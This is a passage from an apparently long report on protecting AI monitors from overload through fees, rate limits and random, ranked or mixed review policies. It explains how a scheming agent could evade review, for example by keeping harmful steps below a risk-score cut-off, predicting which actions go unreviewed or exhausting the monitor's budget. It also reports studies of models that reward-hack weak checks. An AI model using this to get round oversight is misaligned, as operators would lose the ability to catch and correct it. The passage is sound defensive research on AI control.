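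Similar rules in Italy and Canada made it harder to trade without moving the price. Jørgensen and colleagues think the Oslo fee avoided this because its design encourages traders to keep offering to buy and sell. A fee can therefore reduce volume without doing much damage, but a badly designed one may discourage activity that others depend on.

India introduced such a fee twice. Aggarwal, Panchapagesan and Thomas (2022), in *When is the order-to-trade ratio fee effective?*, compared trading affected by each fee with trading that was not. When the fee applied to all orders, the ratio fell and market quality improved, mainly because traders lost less to better-informed ones. When it applied only to some orders, it had little effect. Aggarwal and colleagues explain in an earlier version that the exchange introduced the first fee to manage the load on its limited bandwidth, so that fee is the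 closest parallel to a monitor with limited capacity. The two fees also differed in purpose, so the exemptions may not fully explain the different results.

Exemptions are still hard to resist. Lokmat Times' *OTR norms eased for equity options, effective from April 6* (2026) reports that India has since loosened the rule for equity options. Orders priced within 40% of the last traded price, or within 20 rupees of it if that range is wider, no longer count towards the penalty. For an option that last traded at 10 rupees, this exempts every order up to 30 rupees.

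An operator could copy the Oslo design by charging only when an agent requires a lot of review per completed task, so agents that are busy because they get a lot done would not be charged. But a search for an intermittent fault can take a lot of work and end in a single small fix, so the charge would sometimes fall on legitimate and valuable tasks. Agents could also lower their ratio of review to completed tasks by splitting tasks into trivial pieces. A charge per token could give users a reason to make their agents log less, and the monitor would then have less information.

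### Fees and honest users

When a government service charges a fee for every request, everyone who uses the service pays. Schmitz and colleagues found that in 14 of their 84 cases, governments had responded by making requests harder or more expensive to submit. For example, Australia considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests, and Japanese authorities blocked some submissions to a public consultation by IP address.

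Governments can often introduce fees quickly, and past surges suggest that fees work. But fees deter poorer people the most, including those entitled to the service, and in many jurisdictions it is illegal to charge for welfare applications. Fees may also fail to deter someone who wants to overwhelm the service. Schmitz and colleagues therefore recommend preparing in advance, so that governments don't have to resort to fees once a surge has begun.

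Schmitz and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the surges, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT appeared. In 26 of the 84 cases, only third parties attributed the surge to AI. The argument about fees rests mainly on older research into how paperwork and charges affect people's use of public services.

Among an operator's users, the equivalent of a poor applicant is someone with a small budget and a task that needs a lot of review. A student's agent might stop halfway through a long analysis because the fee is too high, while a large company's agent continues with less valuable work. Giving each user a free allowance and charging only above it would soften this. Operators could also reduce the review each task needs. Schmitz and colleagues suggest structured forms for government services. Similarly, an agent that fills in fixed fields gives its monitor less to read than one that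 writes free text.

### A price that the agent does not pay

A fee changes behaviour only if whoever controls the behaviour cares about the money. In Oslo, the trading firms paid the fee and could rewrite their programs. An AI agent has no money of its own, and normally nothing happens to it when its user's bill goes up. Zhang and colleagues observe that a model chooses tools based on the state of its task, while only the software around it has access to the total spending. Without a signal from that software, the model favours actions that look like progress.

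The fee can still reduce output indirectly, through users and developers. A user who receives a large bill may tell the agent to print less or switch to a less verbose agent, and a developer whose customers complain may train the next model differently. This could help with an agent that is merely wordy, though only after the bill arrives. It is less likely to help if the user is an employee and the employer pays.

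A fee also doesn't offer much protection against an agent that wants to overload its monitor. The monitor in the example reads 30,000 tokens a second, or 108 million an hour. At the $0.75 per million input tokens given in *Thinking Costs Tokens*, using all of its capacity for an hour would cost $81. Even at ten times that price, the fee could be trivial compared with the damage from one unreviewed action. A firm limit applies regardless of how much anyone is willing to pay.

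The operator could penalize the agent during training for the review compute it uses, but like any penalty on length, this could lead the agent to omit reasoning that the monitor needs. It therefore seems best to use fees to discourage waste among honest users and to rely on firm limits to protect the monitor's budget.

### Limits and useful work

The most common complaint about limits is that they interrupt useful work, and some evidence supports it. Zhang and colleagues ran 24 long tasks with the model Mistral Small 4 under two spending rules. With a fixed cap of 10 cents per session, the agent completed 13. When the software released more money after verifying that the agent had made progress, it completed 22, and the rule never cut a task short. The experiment tested only one model and limited the agent's spending, not the review work it created.

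A monitor's operator could use the same method without weakening the guarantee, because the longest wait, *T* + *b*/*R*, does not depend on *r* as long as *r* stays at or below *R*. In the example, the operator could raise the rate from 20,000 to 28,000 tokens a second for agents with verified progress, and every verdict would still arrive within 25 seconds. The largest backlog would rise only from 700,000 to 740,000 tokens, but a full backlog would take over six minutes to clear instead of 70 seconds. Something other than the agent must verify the progress, and the extra rate must come from spare capacity, because an agent can make real progress on its task while also doing harm.

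Well-chosen limits may rarely affect ordinary work. One rule that Zhang and colleagues tested stops a session when the agent's input grows unusually fast. At its moderate setting, the rule was triggered in only 2 of 1,050 harmless runs. Together with three other limits, it stopped all 41 recorded attacks that the researchers replayed. The attacks were meant to run up costs, and replaying recordings does not show how an attacker would adapt to the limits.

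The token bucket has a burst allowance because honest work also comes in bursts. Suppose a search for a fault produces 5 million tokens of test output almost at once. With the example's settings, the first 600,000 go straight to the monitor and the rest follow at 20,000 a second, so the last output reaches the monitor after 220 seconds. That delay seems acceptable for such a large job. If the operator raised the burst allowance to 5 million tokens to avoid the delay, the longest wait for everyone sharing the monitor would rise to almost three minutes.

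The operator can also limit how fast a burst arrives without making it smaller. Le Boudec and Thiran give the bounds for traffic with a peak rate as well as a sustained rate. If the agent may send 50,000 tokens at once and then at most 40,000 a second until it has used up its burst allowance, the longest wait falls from 25 to about 16 seconds, and the largest backlog from 700,000 to 475,000 tokens. The agent's work doesn't finish any sooner, because some of the waiting now happens before the work reaches the monitor's queue. But an action waiting to enter the queue has not yet taken effect, whereas under asynchronous review an action already in the queue has.

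### Harm within the limits

An agent can do serious harm without approaching any limit. A transfer of customer records may take only a few hundred tokens, and harmful sessions need not be longer than harmless ones. In the main set of split-up attacks that Pramod and colleagues built, harmful transcripts averaged 30.4 messages and harmless ones 27.6, too close for any limit on volume to separate them.

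Even with a verdict guaranteed within 25 seconds, an agent can do harm in one or two steps before the verdict arrives, so the operator still has to hold irreversible actions until then. The guarantee makes this more practical, because the operator knows in advance that no hold will last longer than 25 seconds.

A monitor can also miss harm that it reads on time, so the operator might do better to use extra compute for a stronger monitor model than for more speed. If the stronger model needs twice as much compute per token, it will run at half the speed on the same budget. In the example, *R* would fall to 15,000 tokens a second, and the operator would have to cut the agents' sustained rate by at least a quarter to keep any bound at all.

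## Choosing what to review when not everything can be

Rate limits and larger budgets shrink the unreviewed part of an agent's work, but many operators will still be unable to review every action. Premise 4 is that the agent can place a harmful step in the unreviewed part. Its ability to do so depends on how the operator chooses what to review, and mostly on whether the agent can predict that choice.

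### Fixed rules and random ones

Suppose agents take 10,000 actions a day and the monitor can review 1,000. If it reviews them in order of arrival, it will check the first 1,000 and none of the rest, so an agent could tell from the time of day when review had stopped.

Reviewing the 1,000 actions with the highest risk scores catches far more accidents and clumsy misconduct than reviewing 1,000 at random. If ten of the day's actions are harmful and eight of them score in the top tenth, the monitor reads eight, whereas a random tenth would contain one on average. But an agent that knows roughly what raises the score can keep a harmful step below the cut-off. Even without that knowledge, a harmful step can go unreviewed if 1,000 harmless actions score higher.

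How easily an agent can stay below the cut-off depends on what the score measures. If the score measures how suspicious an action looks, the agent may be able to lower it by changing the wording. If it measures what the action can do, such as how much money it pays out or whether it sends data outside the company, the agent can usually lower it only by doing less harm.

Random review gives every action the same chance of being read, so an agent that knows the whole policy still can't tell which actions the monitor will read. The operator must make the random choice after the agent has committed to the action, and somewhere the agent can't see. Reviewing every tenth action covers as many actions as a 10% random sample, but it is as predictable as first-come review.

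Randomising helps a monitor only because it can't review everything. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) models a monitor that examines the agent's full trajectory before responding, and proves that such a monitor never needs to randomise. This result requires the monitor to reliably evaluate everything the agent does, which an overloaded monitor can't do.

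Another option is to let the agent help choose what to review. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), the agent decides whether to act or ask while a human decides whether to trust or oversee, and a review happens only if the agent asks and the human oversees. This saves a lot of reviewing when the agent is cooperative, but an uncooperative agent can avoid all review by never asking, which makes premise 4 true by design.

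### The arithmetic of random review

Let *p* be the chance that the monitor reviews a given step, and *d* the chance that it recognises a harmful step it reviews. One harmful step then escapes with a probability of 1 − *pd*. If the steps are independent, all *k* steps of a harmful plan escape with a probability of (1 − *pd*)^*k*, so:

chance of catching the plan = 1 − (1 − *pd*)^*k*

With *d* at 80%, the chance of catching at least one step is:

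| Share reviewed | 1 step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% | 18% | 56% | 87% |
| 20% | 16% | 58% | 97% | over 99% |
| 100% | 80% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

Reviewing four times as many actions at random raises the chance of catching a single harmful action from 4% to only 16%. If one action can do irreversible harm, the operator has to review every action of that kind before it takes effect. Even then, the reviewer misses a fifth of the harmful ones. A second reviewer would cut that share to 4% if the two made independent mistakes, which is unlikely if both are versions of the same model.

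*Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) describes a system that reviews risky actions. When a pending action triggers one of a set of rules, a language model examines the task, the rules that fired and the agent's most recent records. If the model flags the agent, the system blocks the action and terminates the agent. The system is certain to review an action only if a rule covers it. The model receives a fixed number of records, so they cover less time when the agent is busier.

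The operator has some control over how many steps an agent needs. Suppose an agent could export 10,000 customer records in one action. With a cap of 500 records per export, the same theft takes 20 actions, and randomly reviewing 5% of actions catches it 56% of the time instead of 4%. The cap adds some reviewing work, but only for large exports.

### When the steps are not independent

The formula assumes that the monitor gets a fresh chance to recognise the harm at each reviewed step, which isn't true of a monitor with a blind spot. Suppose *d* is 80% because the monitor always recognises four-fifths of harmful plans and never recognises the rest. Randomly reviewing 5% of steps then catches a 20-step plan 51% of the time instead of 56%. The gap widens with more review, because the blind spot caps the catch rate at 80%.

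The same problem affects audits of organisations. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the formula to an auditor who inspects 8 of a company's 20 data-protection controls each year and recognises a deficient one 80% of the time. One audit has a 32% chance of catching a given deficiency, and three annual audits have a 69% chance. But if the auditor overlooks the deficiency in the first year because the paperwork is convincing, the same paperwork will probably convince them again in the third.

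The chance of catching an attack also depends on whether the operator samples single actions or whole sessions. If all 20 harmful steps are in one session and the operator reviews 5% of sessions, the chance of catching the plan is at most 5%. Sampling single actions spreads the reviews out, but a step from a split-up attack may look innocent by itself. If the monitor recognises only 20% of such steps, the chance of catching the plan falls from 56% to 18%. The operator could restore the missing context by giving the monitor the transcript that precedes each sampled action, but each review would then use far more monitor tokens.

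The monitor may also catch a plan too late to prevent the harm. At 5% review, it catches a 20-step plan within the first ten steps only 34% of the time, and if review is asynchronous, the verdict arrives even later. The 56% figure overstates the protection against a plan that does most of its damage early.

### The inspection game

An inspection game treats the agent's conduct as a choice that depends on the chance of getting caught, whereas the discussion so far has assumed that conduct doesn't change. The idea goes back to the economist Gary Becker, who argued in 1968 that a rational offender compares the gain from a crime with the probability and severity of punishment.

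Let *G* be what the agent gains from a harmful action if nobody detects it, and *L* what it loses if caught. The monitor catches the action with a probability of *pd*, so the expected value of offending is:

(1 − *pd*) × *G* − *pd* × *L*

Offending stops being worthwhile when this falls to zero. Rearranging gives *G* = *pd* × (*G* + *L*), and therefore:

*p* = *G* / (*d* × (*G* + *L*))

If *G* is 1, *L* is 9 and *d* is 0.8, the operator needs to review only 12.5% of actions, because the agent has nine times as much to lose as to gain. For a plan of 20 independent steps with the same total gain and loss, reviewing about 0.7% of steps is enough.

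The formula assumes that an agent forfeits the gain when caught. It may keep the gain from an irreversible action, since a later verdict doesn't bring the data back. The required rate is then *G* / (*dL*), or 13.9% in the example. If the loss is too small, even full review won't deter the agent. With *d* at 0.8, an agent that forfeits its gain when caught will still offend if *L* is less than a quarter of *G*.

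Reviewers have incentives too. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models an AI "solver" that can misbehave and an auditor whose payoff falls with each audit. Suppose a catch adds 10 to the auditor's payoff, an audit subtracts 1 and false alarms subtract nothing. Auditing is then worthwhile only if more than 10% of the solver's answers are bad, and in equilibrium 10% of them are. Doubling the penalty for the solver halves the audit rate but leaves the share of bad answers at 10%, because the auditor audits less as the solver becomes more cautious.

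An operator can avoid this outcome by committing to a review rate and keeping it even when the reviews find nothing. This is hard because after six months without findings, cutting reviews looks like an obvious way to save compute, even though the reviews may be the reason there was nothing to find.

### Whether deterrence works on an AI system

Deterrence requires that the agent has something to lose and that the possible loss affects what it does. During training, a model can lose reward. Agarwal and colleagues use "incentive" to mean only that training makes a behaviour more likely, without assuming that the model thinks about rewards. So a model could become less likely to misbehave without weighing the possible loss.

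The best evidence that scarce audits can have this effect comes from *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026). They trained small language models on programming and arithmetic problems with a weak automatic check that the models could cheat. A stronger check exposed the cheating but took too many resources to run on every answer. In the programming problems, an answer that passed the weak check earned a reward of 3.5, an honest failure 0.5 and a detected cheat −2.5. About a quarter of answers were cheats at the start.

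Randomly auditing a third of the passing answers still left 46% to 56% of answers as cheats in the last ten of 40 training steps. This is consistent with the inspection formula. A successful cheat gained 3 over an honest failure and a detected one lost 3, so random audits would have had to cover half of the passing answers to deter cheating. A harsher penalty lowers that threshold. On the arithmetic problems, Li and colleagues tested a penalty that lowered it to about 14%, and random audits of 28% did suppress cheating. However, these models were 6 to 12 percentage points less accurate on new problems than models trained with targeted audits.

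The targeted audits went first to problems where few of the model's answers had passed. This training method compares each answer with the others for the same problem, so it reinforces a cheating answer most when few others pass. On the programming problems, targeting drove cheating to nearly zero within about ten steps and used half as many audits as random selection. Targeting did no better than random selection when a detected cheat received the same reward as an honest failure (*L* = 0).

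These models had 3 to 4 billion parameters, and the formula is only a rough guide to training that compares answers in groups. Li and colleagues also assume that the strong check is reliable, but a monitor isn't, so penalising flags could teach a model to hide misconduct. OpenAI leaves the reward unchanged after a flag to try to avoid this, but that also sets *L* to zero during training.

Agarwal and colleagues trained a solver and an auditor together on programming problems and adjusted the rewards as both models changed. The share of wrong programs submitted by the solver fell from 62% to 29%, but stayed at about 60% when the rewards were fixed. The drop came partly from the solver declining more problems, and on a separate benchmark it solved fewer problems overall than a solver trained with simple fixed rewards. Agarwal and colleagues ran each version only once.

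After training, a flag doesn't change the model's behaviour unless the developer retrains it, so deterrence depends on whether the model reasons about the consequences of being flagged. It could lose the chance to finish its task, its access to tools or, if the developer retrains it, its current goals. A model's *L* is zero if it is indifferent to all of these, and effectively zero if it expects to be replaced next month whatever it does. It is difficult to measure how much a model cares about these losses, and its own answers are weak evidence if the developer worries that it is uncooperative.

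Deterrence doesn't prevent accidents or misunderstandings. It probably works best on the people who use agents, since a customer who directs an agent to do harm can lose an account or face prosecution. An operator should therefore set review rates by the chance of detection, which doesn't depend on motives, and not lower them because the agent supposedly has a lot to lose if caught.

### Audits against an adversary who knows the policy

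Computer scientists have studied how to divide scarce audits when the adversary knows the policy. They usually model the problem as a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a policy and the other observes it before acting. *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) justifies this model by the security principle that a mechanism should work even if everyone knows how it works.

In one example, a hospital audits employees' access to patient records. It can audit one target at a time, and it chooses how likely each target is to be audited and how severe the punishment is. Punishment also harms the hospital, because a fearful workplace is less productive. An employee then picks the target with the best expected return.

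The best policy is to choose audits at random but audit the more valuable targets more often, rather than follow a fixed ranking or an even lottery. Suppose undetected misuse is worth 4 to the employee at one target and 1 at another. If the hospital always audits the valuable target, the employee gains 1 from the other. If it tosses a coin, the employee attacks the valuable one and expects to gain 2. If it audits the valuable target 80% of the time and the other 20%, the employee expects to gain only 0.8 from either. With a punishment of 1 for being caught, the best split is 71% to 29%, and the expected gain falls to 0.43.

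The punishment level makes the best policy hard to compute when there are many targets. Blocki and colleagues give an algorithm that approximates that policy as closely as desired in a reasonable time, but they do not test it on data. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) extends the model to several auditors who can each check only some violations, and allows a separate punishment for each target.

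Schlenker, Xu and colleagues applied the approach to security alerts in *Don't Bury your Head in Warnings* (2017). In their model, inspired by a US Air Force unit, analysts differ in speed and expertise, and an attacker chooses which system to attack and how. They tested it on randomly generated games in which the defender's loss was between 1 and 10 for an undetected attack and zero for a detected one. With ten analysts, 20 systems and four types of alert, the average loss was 7.52 under their policy, 9.09 when analysts took the highest-priority alerts first and 9.65 when they chose at random.

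Plain random assignment did worse than a predictable ranking, and both tended to overprotect some systems and leave others exposed. Random review should evidently give more weight to actions that could do more damage. Even the best policy left a large loss, so better assignment couldn't make up for having too few analysts.

Of these studies, *Get Your Workload in Order* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2018) comes closest to a real overload. Each workday, Vanderbilt University Medical Center recorded about 1.8 million accesses to patient records, which raised more than 30,000 alerts. Yan and colleagues had the auditor pick the order of alert types at random, with carefully chosen probabilities, and cap the time spent on each type so that a surge in one type could not use up the whole budget.

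Yan and colleagues tested the policy on 28 workdays of Vanderbilt's logs, with seven alert types and a sample of 50 employees who might misuse 50 patients' records. Once the budget reached 90 audits, about a fifth of the average number of alerts, no employee in the model had anything to gain from a violation. Always starting with the most damaging type of alert did very poorly, because employees could predict which alerts would go unaudited. The results were similar on a public data set of 1,000 credit applications. They chose the gains and penalties themselves and call them ad hoc, so the one-fifth figure isn't a target for other operators.

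Their model also assumes that attackers can't change the number of ordinary alerts, because a few undetected attacks wouldn't be worth the trouble. That is plausible for hospital employees but close to the opposite of the truth for AI agents, which can produce more activity with almost no effort. *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (2019) criticizes earlier models, including the one by Schlenker and colleagues, for a related assumption, that the number of false alerts is fixed and known to both sides. These results apply to agents only if something else limits how many alerts they can cause.

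Researchers have begun to apply budgeted auditing to AI agents. *BRA-Audit* (2026) allocates a limited number of audits within groups of agents that work together. It tests how well this method chooses where to look for sabotage when 20% of the agents are instructed to spread false claims or corrupt intermediate results. Testing the method against agents that try to use up the audit budget would be different and probably harder.

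### A mixed policy

An operator can combine the methods so that each covers a weakness of the others. Suppose again that agents take 10,000 actions a day, of which 200 are irreversible, and that the monitor can review 1,000. The operator could divide the reviews as follows:

- 200 for the irreversible actions, all reviewed before they take effect
- 490 for a random 5% of the 9,800 reversible actions
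- 310 for the reversible actions with the highest risk scores among the rest

With *d* at 80%, this policy compares as follows with using all 1,000 reviews the same way. A "low score" means the harmful step would fall below the cut-off.

| Harm | Ranked review only | Random review only | Mixed policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One irreversible action, low score | 0% | 8% | 80% |
| One reversible step, high score | 80% | 8% | 80% |
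| 20 reversible steps, low scores | 0% | 81% | 56% |
| One reversible step, low score | 0% | 8% | 4% |

The 200 guaranteed reviews protect against the harm that random review handles worst. The ranked reviews are mainly useful against accidents. If agents accidentally take 12 harmful reversible steps and nine of them are among the 310 highest scores, the monitor catches about seven. Using those 310 reviews to enlarge the random sample instead would catch 0.3 on average.

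The random reviews are the only protection against an agent that knows how the scores work. They also let the operator check how well the scores work, because they sample actions that the ranking would have ignored. But even if the operator finds nothing in 490 random reviews, as many as 75 of the 9,800 steps could still be harmful, at the 95% confidence level, assuming a reviewer has an 80% chance of recognizing a harmful step.

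A single reversible step with a low score has a 96% chance of not being caught. The operator has to accept this or make such steps less harmful, for example by keeping backups so that the steps are easy to undo. Moving 100 reviews from the ranked part to the random part would raise the chance of catching the 20-step plan from 56% to 63%, but the chance of catching a single step would rise only from 4% to 5%.

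Random reviews protect the operator only if a surge in actions can't displace them. Suppose the number of reversible actions rises fivefold to 49,000. A fixed 490 random reviews would then catch the 20-step plan only 15% of the time. Continuing to review 5% of them at random would take 2,450 reviews, more than twice the monitor's capacity, so the operator would need more monitoring capacity or a rate limit.

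A surge in irreversible actions could also displace the random reviews, since reviewing 1,000 such actions would use the entire budget. The operator can let reviews of irreversible actions draw on the ranked part of the budget but not the random part. The monitor can then review up to 510 irreversible actions a day, and the rest wait. This delays some legitimate work, but using the random part would leave every low-scoring action unreviewed on the busiest days.
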